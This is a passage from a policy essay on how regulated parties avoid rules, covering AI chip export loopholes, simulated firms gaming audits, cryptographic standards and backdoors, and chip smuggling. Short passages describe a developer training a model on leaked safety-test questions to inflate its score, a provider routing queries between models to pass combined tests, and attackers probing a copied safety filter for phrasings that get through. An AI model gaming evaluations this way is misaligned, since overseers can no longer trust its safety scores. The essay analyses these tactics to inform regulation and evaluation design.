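The purpose of these controls has also changed. President Trump later approved sales of the H200, which has nine times the processing power that the export thresholds allow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, so a Chinese company that buys H200s under licence is not evading the controls.

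### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

For a year, it was unclear whether sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces the confusion to moving the licence requirement from one section of the regulations to another. Since November 2023, BIS had required licences for sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they operated. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and exporters had to work out whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that it had remained in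 force.

Bloomberg's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Hawkins) reports that some officials disagreed with BIS and thought such sales had been legal until that day. On BIS's reading, a server maker that supplied a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence broke the law, but on these officials' reading it complied. The scale of such sales is unknown. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters report, cites one industry source who put the number of chips exported in the hundreds of thousands. Hawkins found it unclear whether any sales had occurred, and Nvidia said its partners had always acted as though there were no loophole. The guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had.

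Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without importing any. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. That reading was sensible when the main concern was where a machine ended up, but it left a large gap once the concern became who could train a model. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

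The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each. The rule also covers chips that an operator switches to such customers after export, and existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence.

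A company can avoid a limit that applies to each data centre separately by splitting its computing between several. Suppose a Chinese company wants 2,100 H100s and rents 700 from each of three data centres that have few other Chinese customers. Each centre provides about 11 million units, which is below the limit of 12 million. BIS anticipated part of this by counting "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and balance their workloads as a single whole. Three unlinked sites would still escape the limit, but they would be much less useful for training one large model, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as aimed at the training of advanced models. The separation would hardly matter for running finished models. US export regulations also ban acts intended to evade them, so deliberate splitting could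 be an offence if officials could prove the intent. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers. Some will do this to keep clear records and others to stay under the limit, and the two will look alike from outside.

The rule has exemptions, including one for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to US-based companies, and that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions. These measures address smuggling as well as rental.

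### Simulated firms

Regulators rarely see avoidance clearly enough to measure it, so some researchers have simulated it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) examines whether a clearer rule makes it easier for firms to find the limit of what is legal. In the simulation, 80 firms choose among seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. They learn which strategies are profitable by trial and error and by copying successful rivals. Each firm has a risk level, and the law sets a maximum that starts at 0.58. A firm counts as clustering at the boundary if its risk is within 0.045 below the maximum. The study ran each of five regimes 30 times with different random seeds, for 240 periods per run, and averaged the last 30 percent of each run.

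| Regime | Firms just inside the limit | Violation rate | Consumer harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 |
| Clear rule, never updated | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 |
| Clear rule, updated when harm or clustering rises | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 |
| Clear rule, regulator learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 18.5% | 0.183 |
| Clear rule, randomised audits and outcome checks | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 |

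Clearer rules led to more clustering and more harm. Ordinary updating reduced harm slightly but barely changed clustering, because firms moved to the new boundary. The learning regulator did better, but changed its rules about 13 times as much. Combining randomised audits with outcome checks reduced both clustering and harm without increasing the average number of audits. The outcome checks contributed much more than randomisation to reducing harm. When Xufeng He removed the checks, harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing randomisation raised it only to 0.179.

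Some of this follows from his assumptions that clearer rules also help firms adjust faster and copy one another more. When clarity improved only the precision of measurement, clustering was 37.6 percent, barely above the figure for the vague rule. Even in a variant with high penalties, almost half of firms' choices under the clear rule were open violations, which does not resemble nuclear power or aviation. The vague rule also had the lowest harm score, but that score leaves out the cost to firms of not knowing what the law requires.

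Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, studied dishonest reporting. A simulated firm reports one figure in each of 12 rounds, and the benchmark pits five ways of shading the figure against five audit policies. The auditor knows the true figure but allows for sampling error, using the margin

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

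where $p$ is the reported share and $n$ the number of cases behind it. At $p=0.5$, the margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A firm that exaggerates by 5 points can therefore escape by reporting on fewer cases. Four of the five policies never caught this. The fifth required at least 500 cases and caught it at the first audit, though it would also flag an honest firm that had only 100. A firm that knew the audit dates and lied only between them escaped all five. When the auditor drew the dates at random and kept them private, it caught both of the simple substitutes the researchers tried, in every run.

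Neither study contains data on a real firm. Their results show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a pattern, and can expose a rule that fails against even a crude strategy. They cannot show how common the behaviour is or how large its effects would be in a real industry. A rule's success in a simulation is also weaker evidence than its failure, because a company's lawyers can think of strategies the programmer did not.

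### Comparing the repairs

A purpose clause, which states what the law is for, is the easiest fix. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends one because it guides courts when the wording is unclear, but concedes there is little evidence on whether such clauses work. They probably help least against careful avoiders, who choose conduct that the wording plainly allows. In the MP3 case, the judges recognised that their reading would make the law largely ineffective, but still followed its text.

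Using several proxies at once forces an avoider to satisfy all of them, which made the H20 a much weaker chip for training than the H800. But Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that tests that each work alone can fail when combined. Suppose a provider must average more than 70 on each of two tests. One of its models scores 100 and 60, and another scores 60 and 100, so both fail. If the provider sends each query to one of the two models at random, it averages 80 on both tests and passes without improving either model. A regulator can tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but it will then also reject some providers that genuinely comply.

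Randomised audits add little cost, and the benchmark suggests that they matter most when firms would otherwise know the dates. Outcome checks test a rule's purpose more directly than any of these measures, and they had the largest effect in He's simulation. But they only work if someone can see the harm. A regulator can check whether customers were overcharged, but it cannot wait for thousands of deaths to learn that a threshold was too high. For AI, the practical substitute is to test what models can do, including some models below the compute threshold. These tests are also proxies, but they are more closely related to the danger than a count of operations is.

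Delegated power lets an agency revise a rule without waiting for the legislature. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promised to control any chip redesigned around a limit "the very next day", but BIS took about a year to announce limits that covered the A800 and H800. The government applied them to Nvidia's chips within a week, but the rule did not take general effect until a month after the announcement. Acting quickly can also cause problems. The confusion over subsidiaries began when officials announced that they would stop enforcing one rule without putting another in its place.

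Of the AI rules discussed here, the EU's approach to thresholds seems the soundest. Most developers can tell from a number whether the rules cover their model, and the Commission can still apply the rules to a dangerous model that falls below it. How well this works depends on whether the Commission looks for such models.

### The objection from the rule of law

Several of these repairs make the law less certain. People should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids, and vague offences let officials choose whom to punish. One US appeals court rejected the broad reading of the computer crime law because "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". This is a strong objection, and the seizures from honest depositors show that the problem occurs in practice.

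It applies most strongly to penalties, and regulators can put much of the uncertainty in other parts of the system. Xufeng He recommends randomising who gets inspected while keeping the legal duty fixed and public. A suspicious outcome would normally lead to a review, with reasons and a chance to contest them, instead of automatic liability. The 2023 chip rules offer another model. They created a "gray zone", described in Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), for chips that were below the new density limit but contrary to the rule's intention. A seller might have to notify the government before exporting such a chip. The seller faces delay and may lose the sale, but gets an answer before it can break the law.

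The recent rules are harder to defend on this ground. BIS published its reading of the subsidiary rule a year after the confusion began, and Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal. Exporters can comply with a duty to ask first only for chips they have not yet shipped.

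## What to publish and what to keep secret

Regulators publish rules so that people can follow them, but adversaries read them too. A regulator can respond by keeping part of the system secret, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with the size of the attacking force in its design basis threat. Cryptographers have argued over this kind of secrecy since the nineteenth century. Most now want a defence to depend on as few secrets as possible, and those secrets to be easy to change.

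### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for an army's cipher in January 1883. The second, given in English in Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". In the wording cryptographers usually use today, a system should stay secure when the adversary knows everything about it except the key. The key is a short secret, such as a word or a number, that determines how the method scrambles a message.

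Kerckhoffs was thinking of the French army's code dictionary. Everyone who used it needed a copy, and if the enemy captured one in battle, the army would have to compile and distribute a new dictionary. Correspondents can change a key just by agreeing on a new one, and his third requirement was that they could do this whenever they liked. Gantmann and Akhawe observe that people often forget this requirement, but even a short secret is nearly as fragile as a codebook if nobody can change it.

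A designer can follow the principle without publishing anything, by assuming that the enemy has the plans. The separate argument for publication is that outsiders find mistakes. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy, because officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that reveal keys. He had seen how weak existing ciphers were. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the war ministry on a Sunday when the cipher official was away, and a staff officer read it without the key in a few hours.

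Inspectors keep secret when they will come and what they will check. These secrets are much more like keys than mechanisms, because few people need to know an inspection's date, it only has to stay secret until the inspector arrives, and the inspector can draw a new one for the next visit. A firm that learns the dates can time its lies around them, as Burnat and Davidson's simulated firm did.

### The Clipper chip

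In April 1993, the US government announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt communications but let officials with a court order decrypt them. It used a classified cipher named SKIPJACK, and every message carried a field from which those officials could recover the key (Smid, 2021, *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*). Outside cryptographers objected that they could not examine the cipher, so the government chose five experts to review it. The experts reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few critics changed their minds.

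The experts were apparently right about SKIPJACK, which cryptographers considered strong for its key length when the government published it in 1998. The flaw was in the access system around it. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that a receiving chip checked the access field only with a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try made-up fields until one passed, which took under an hour, and then send messages that the receiving chip could decrypt but officials could not.

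Blaze's attack let people who were willing to tamper with the system use a strong cipher without giving officials access. It did not expose honest users' messages. The scheme would therefore mostly have reached people who hadn't tried to evade it, and they would also have carried the risk that someone stole or misused the stored keys. Any mandated access route has to resist both the user who wants to disable it and the outsider who wants to use it. Smid notes that key recovery worked better inside companies, which wanted to be able to read their own files if an employee lost a key.

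US firms, which already had to weaken the encryption they exported, also doubted that foreign customers would buy a product with American access built in. By 2001 the government had virtually abandoned the scheme.

### Choosing a cipher in public

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards, needed to replace its ageing cipher, but few people would have trusted a government design after Clipper. NIST also could not compel private firms to use the cipher it chose. In January 1997, it announced a public contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and asked outsiders to comment on the requirements before anyone submitted a design.

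Each team had to supply a full specification, source code and its own analysis of known attacks. NIST received 21 packages, of which six were incomplete, and published the other 15, which came from ten countries. NIST had no money to pay for outside research, but the winner would have the honour of designing the standard, and anyone who broke a candidate could publish a paper about it. Each team also had a reason to look for weaknesses in its rivals' work.

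At the first conference, in August 1998, cryptographers proposed attacks from the floor. By the second, in March 1999, people had claimed attacks on five of the 15 designs. Participants there also discussed how to measure a cipher's margin of safety. Ciphers of this type repeat a scrambling step, called a round, many times. If a design has ten rounds and the best attack breaks a seven-round version, the margin is three rounds. NIST polled the audience, and the top five designs were the ones it later chose as finalists. Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, received 77 votes in favour and one against, while two of the designs with claimed attacks received one in favour and 86 against.

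The *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* describes the evaluation that led to the choice of Rijndael as very long and complex. The finished standard followed in December 2001, nearly five years after the announcement. The choice of a foreign design probably helped the standard's reputation as much as the technical papers did, because a rigged contest would have been unlikely to produce a foreign winner.

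NIST never solved one problem with the arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was also studying the candidates. If it had found a weakness and classified the finding, NIST would have had to reject a design without saying why. This never happened, but Smid recalls that the two agencies had discussed the possibility, found no good answer and gone ahead in the hope that it would not arise.

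### A candidate that broke

NIST opened a similar contest in December 2016, this time for methods that would resist quantum computers. In July 2022 it chose its first four algorithms and kept four more under study (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025, *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*). One of the four still under study was SIKE, a way for two parties to agree on a secret key. Its public keys were exceptionally small, at less than 600 bytes.

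That same month, researchers broke SIKE. The attack took about an hour on standard hardware and needed no quantum computer, according to *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum-Safe Security* (2025). In SIKE, each party's secret was a map from one elliptic curve (the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2=x^3+ax+b$) to another. Each party also published where its map sent certain agreed points, so that the two could combine their secrets. *MCSI* (2026) credits Castryck and Decru with recovering the keys from those extra points. A related family of methods that publishes no such points was unaffected. SIKE's designers accepted the result and advised people to stop using SIKE.

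NIST had not adopted SIKE when the attack was published, so the contest worked as intended. But the design had been public since 2017, and cryptographers took more than four years to find the attack. An open contest reveals only the attacks that people choose to publish. An intelligence service that had found this one in 2019 would have had good reason to keep it secret and hope that NIST picked SIKE.

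Alagic and colleagues explain that NIST avoids relying on one kind of mathematics because it doesn't want a single breakthrough to leave it without a usable standard. In March 2025 it selected HQC, whose security rests on a different problem from the main standard's. Reactor designers vary their shutdown channels for the same reason.

AI is making this kind of review faster. HAWK, a digital signature scheme in a later NIST contest, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before Claude Mythos Preview found an improved attack, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The model also found a new attack on versions of AES with fewer encryption rounds than the full cipher. Anthropic reports that neither result affects systems in use. Open review benefits from such tools only if the people using them publish what they find.

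### A standard with a suspected backdoor

A few years after AES, NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Software makes keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$. Points on a curve can be added together, so $dQ$ means $Q$ added to itself $d$ times. Computing $dQ$ is easy, but working back from $dQ$ to $d$ is impractical on a well-chosen curve. At each step the generator held a secret number $s$. It put out most of the digits of the first coordinate of $sQ$, and took the first coordinate of $sP$ as its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number $d$ for which $P=dQ$. An eavesdropper with that number could take the output point and compute

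$$d(sQ)=s(dQ)=sP,$$

which gives the generator's next secret number and everything it will produce afterwards. The generator held back 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try.

Nobody can tell by looking at $P$ and $Q$ whether somebody knows $d$. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that somebody might, but NIST kept the standard. It advised against using the generator only in 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and removed it the following year. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states flatly that the NSA inserted a backdoor. Outsiders can't prove this because nobody has published $d$, but few cryptographers now offer an innocent explanation.

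In 2016, NIST adopted openness, balance, transparency, integrity and technical merit as written principles for developing its cryptographic standards. It has also set up a board to choose published standards for re-examination. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2021) was the first review. The board may be the more useful change, because outsiders had publicly described the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG for six years, but nobody had a duty to act on it.

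### Constants that nobody explained

The NSA also supplied the numbers behind NIST's standard elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet traffic. NIST published the curves in 2000 with a 20-byte "seed" for each. Running the seed through a scrambling function called a hash gives one coefficient of the curve's equation. The hash was meant to show that nobody had picked the coefficient directly. But someone who secretly knew how to attack a rare type of curve could have tried seeds until one produced a curve of that type.

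NIST gave no source for the seeds. Suspicion of NSA designs was already common, and *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* traces it to a signature standard of the early 1990s. *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, by the security researcher Steve Weis, shows that NIST answered his public records request in 2019 by saying it had no relevant documents. The best available story, retold in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), was that an NSA mathematician had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and forgotten the exact words.

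In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to discover that the NSA had actually generated the seeds with an ordinary random-number function started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the seeds with his own version of the procedure. The seed for P-256, the most widely used curve, was the 1,842nd that the program tried after starting from a clock reading in the early hours of 16 August 1997.

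This limits how much anyone could have rigged. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it had

$$63{,}000{,}000\times 16\approx 1{,}000{,}000{,}000\approx 2^{30}$$

options. The most detailed published theory of a backdoor needed about $2^{70}$, a trillion times as many. A billion options would be enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a million, but such a weakness would have had to escape more than 25 years of searching. One oddity remains. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has worked out why the NSA dropped the others.

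The harm from the missing explanation is hard to measure. Anthropic notes that most researchers already trusted the curves, while Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged public confidence in sound systems. He now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival. The NSA could have avoided this harm in 2000 with a few lines of code and a clock reading. A designer can also use digits of $\pi$, as a German-led group did for its curves in 2005. Even this leaves the designer some freedom, because there are many respectable constants and many ways to turn one into a curve. The designer should therefore publish the method before computing the result.

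### A certified chip with weak keys

Laboratories had certified the security chips that the German company Infineon sold for identity cards and computers, under both international and US schemes. Few people outside the company and the laboratories could read the code that generated the chips' keys. Those keys were for RSA, a system whose security depends on two large primes that nobody can guess. To save time, the code chose only primes of the form

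$$p=kM+(65537^a \bmod M),$$

where $M$ is the product of the first few dozen or more primes and the chip varied only $k$ and $a$. That left far fewer primes than a random choice would, and an attacker could use the pattern to recover many private keys from public ones.

Researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's confidential code, in October 2017. They had found it by noticing a pattern in the public keys, without needing the code. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly three-quarters of a million identity cards. Keeping the code confidential had excluded people who might have reported the flaw years earlier, but it did not hide the flaw from an attacker who looked closely at the keys.

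### Proof that needs no trust in the maker

Certification requires the public to trust the laboratory, but a machine-checked proof requires much less trust. The author writes a precise statement about a program, such as "no input makes it write outside its own memory", and a chain of small logical steps leading to it. A separate program, the checker, tests every step against fixed rules. If the checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether the author was honest, careless or an AI model. Readers still have to trust the checker, which can be small and open to everyone, and agree that the statement is the right one.

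Such proofs used to take years of expert work, so hardly anyone wrote them for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that these programs finish without a crash or a memory error for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

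A formal proof covers only the properties it states. Infineon's key generator could have been proved never to crash and always to return two primes of the right length. But its customers needed primes that nobody could guess, and nobody had stated that property precisely enough to check. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a firm that sells this expertise, but their point still holds. A regulator that accepts proofs should therefore publish the statements it requires to be proved, so that outsiders can look for what they leave out. For many of the dangers of AI, no such statement exists yet; for example, nobody has formally defined "gives no useful help to a weapon builder".

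### What regulators and evaluators withhold

Kerckhoffs could demand a system that stays secure when its design is known because a cipher has a key. An attacker who knows all about AES still faces at least $2^{128}$ possible keys. A power station has no equivalent of a key, so if inspectors find that a camera misses part of a fence, anyone who reads the finding can exploit the gap until the owner moves the camera. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore publishes how many problems its security inspectors found and roughly how serious they were, but withholds the details.

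Withholding details is reasonable while a weakness remains open. The researchers who discovered the ROCA vulnerability told Infineon in February 2017 and waited until October to go public. But secrecy also protects a regulator that has been too lenient, and the operator is unlikely to complain, so someone outside the agency has to see the withheld material. Without access to the secret record, GAO's auditors could not have reported that commissioners had removed weapons from the design basis threat.

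AI evaluators keep test questions private for a different reason. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of dangerous requests, and its developer has obtained half the questions on a safety test and trained the model to refuse those. It will score

$$0.5\times 100\%+0.5\times 60\%=80\%,$$

without being much safer on requests that are not on the test. The leak need not be deliberate, because published questions end up on web pages that developers collect for training. Some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish anyway.

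When test questions are private, outsiders cannot find the ones that are ambiguous or wrong, and a developer that fails has trouble contesting the result. An evaluator can reduce these problems by publishing its method, its scoring rules and some sample questions, and by releasing old questions once it has replaced them, except the dangerous ones. It can also publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the question file before testing, so that it can later prove it did not change the test to suit the result. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash or, in practice, make a different file that matches it. When the evaluator later shows the questions to the public or to an auditor, they can check that the file matches the hash. An inspector could do the same with a year's inspection dates, provided the file also contained a long random number. Otherwise, a firm could hash every likely schedule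 and see which one matched.

### Sorting the secrets

Based on these cases, a regulator should publish a mechanism, and the reason for each choice in it, before anyone depends on it. The regulator should keep a fact secret only while an adversary who learned it could use it before the defender could change it, and should show everything it withholds to someone independent.

| Information | Treatment | When it becomes public |
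|---|---|---|
| Standards, algorithms and security requirements | Publish, and invite attacks | Before adoption |
| Constants and thresholds | Publish with the method that produced them | Before adoption |
| Test methods and scoring rules | Publish | Before the first test |
| Test questions | Withhold, and replace regularly | After replacement, unless dangerous in themselves |
| Inspection dates and targets | Withhold, and draw at random | After the inspection |
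| Details of an open weakness | Tell the owner and an independent overseer | After repair, or at a fixed deadline |
| Keys and passwords | Withhold, and change at will | Never while in use |

The timing of publication matters most for mechanisms. Because SIKE was published before it was adopted, the discovery that it could be broken did little more than embarrass its designers. The same discovery after adoption would have exposed everyone who relied on it. An agency that has already deployed a secret mechanism has a harder choice, and should probably let a wide group of outsiders examine it in confidence before publishing it. The deadline for publishing unrepaired weaknesses prevents an owner from keeping one secret indefinitely by never repairing it. The deadline would do little good where repair is impossible, as with a flaw in equipment that nobody can replace for years.

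The rule does not settle the case that worried NIST during the AES contest, in which an intelligence agency knows of a flaw in a candidate and won't let anyone explain it. NIST could have dropped that candidate without giving reasons, but people would then have suspected the winner. It could also have put all the candidates through another round of public review and hoped someone found the flaw independently. That would have been slower, but everyone could have checked the evidence for the eventual choice.

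Many AI developers use filters that block dangerous requests. An attacker with a copy of a filter can test millions of phrasings in private until one gets through. Unlike an encryption system, the filter has no key that the developer can change, and retraining it may not fix the weakness. Developers can sensibly keep a filter's exact workings private, but they should assume that attackers will eventually learn them and should not rely on the filter alone.

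## Controlling a scarce input

The basic principles of an atomic bomb have been public since 1945, but building one still requires weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, which very few plants can produce. A regulator who cannot keep a technology's design secret may still be able to control an essential input. Analysts call an input a chokepoint if every maker needs it and a few parties can withhold it.

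Controlling a chokepoint works best when the technology needs the input, the input is hard to make, only a few parties make it, officials can detect its production or movement, and nothing else can replace it. Control can fail if even one of these conditions is missing. For instance, if an input is hard to make but easy to replace, withholding it mostly helps whoever sells the replacement.

| Condition | Fissile material | Encryption software | AI chips |
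|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | For every nuclear weapon | For most private communication | For training frontier models, in large numbers |
| Hard to make | Yes | No | Yes |
| Few makers | Mostly governments and their contractors | Any competent programmer | A handful of firms |
| Detectable | Fairly, through large plants and radioactive traces | Hardly at all | Poorly, once sold |
| Hard to substitute | Yes | No | Partly, and less each year |

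### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, with only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them using their mass difference of about 1 percent. Most modern plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so the gas has to pass through a long series of them. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel. Extracting it, which is called reprocessing, requires dissolving intensely radioactive spent fuel behind heavy shielding.

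Enrichment is hard to police because making reactor fuel is most of the work of making bomb material. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235. Enriching the uranium to 4 percent for reactor fuel leaves those 7 atoms in a total of 175, and enriching it to 90 percent for weapons leaves them in a total of about 8. A plant that makes reactor fuel has already removed 825 of the roughly 992 atoms it would have to remove for a bomb. This is why supplier states try to control enrichment equipment as well as uranium.

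Countries that export nuclear technology coordinate their controls mainly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Members agree to sell listed nuclear equipment only under safeguards and to be especially cautious about exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its secret weapons programme as ordinary industrial goods, so the group added a second list for dual-use goods.

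The Nuclear Suppliers Group's export controls did not stop several states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Israel had French help with its reactor at Dimona before the group existed. South Africa enriched its own uranium, built six bombs and later dismantled them. Pakistan and North Korea both tested weapons after the group began work.

Pakistan's route to nuclear weapons is the hardest case for supplier controls. In the early 1970s, the metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. His buyers then acquired parts from Western firms, often components that no export list named. Once Pakistan's plant was working, Khan's network sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had centrifuge parts made in a Malaysian factory. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted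 a ship carrying some of these parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

Khan's network weakened two of the five conditions for everyone. It sold designs that only a few companies had held, and it showed that ordinary workshops could make many of the parts. But his customers still found enrichment difficult. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until 2006, and Libya never got a plant working.

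In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Supplier controls are just one reason, because many capable states decided they were safer without a bomb or accepted an ally's protection. But the controls made building a bomb slow and expensive, which gave diplomats and intelligence services years to respond.

### Encryption software

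For most of the 1990s, US export rules classed strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally sell abroad only products with weak keys, often 40 bits long, which allowed $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) possible values. In January 1997, a graduate student broke a 40-bit challenge key in three and a half hours using a few hundred workstations.

Software met almost none of the conditions for a chokepoint. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption from published papers, and anyone could copy it for free and send it across borders without passing customs. PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had broken export law, then dropped the case. The rules restricted source code on a disk but not in a printed book, so Zimmermann's company published the code for a 1997 version on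 paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish his own cipher, argued in court that source code was speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and so did an appeals panel in 1999, though the full appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question. In January 2000, the government allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a review, and let programmers post open-source code if they notified officials.

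The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, which may have helped intelligence agencies. They also led engineers to build weak "export-grade" options into the protocols that secure web traffic, so that US and foreign versions could communicate. Many engineers left these options in place long after the rules changed.

In March 2015, researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter their opening messages so that the site offered an export-grade key. Several common browsers had bugs that made them accept this key even though they had asked for a strong one. Breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same weak key, so one break could expose many connections. Logjam, announced that May, attacked a different method of agreeing on keys. Most of the work of breaking it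 depends on a large prime number, and most of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of preparation, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

Customs officers can seize a centrifuge without making other centrifuges less safe. The encryption rules, however, worked by weakening the product itself, and that weakness still endangered Americans as well as foreigners 15 years after the rules were relaxed.

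### Who makes AI chips, and how they leak

Advanced AI chips are much closer to centrifuges than to software in difficulty of production. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the research centre CSIS, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, and that designing one leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A few governments acting together can therefore control almost the whole supply.

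Detection is much harder. Tavenner (2026) explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. In written testimony to Congress, Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when the United States tightened its limits. His industry sources said that large operations were under way by early 2024, and that some smugglers later learned to fool inspectors with copied serial numbers.

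Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is close to the central estimate of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90 percent range of 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. Because the chips differ in power, Epoch AI also converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Its central estimate through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents.

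Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It first counted the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate channels, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of these. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, though in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia accounted for only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown where the rest went.

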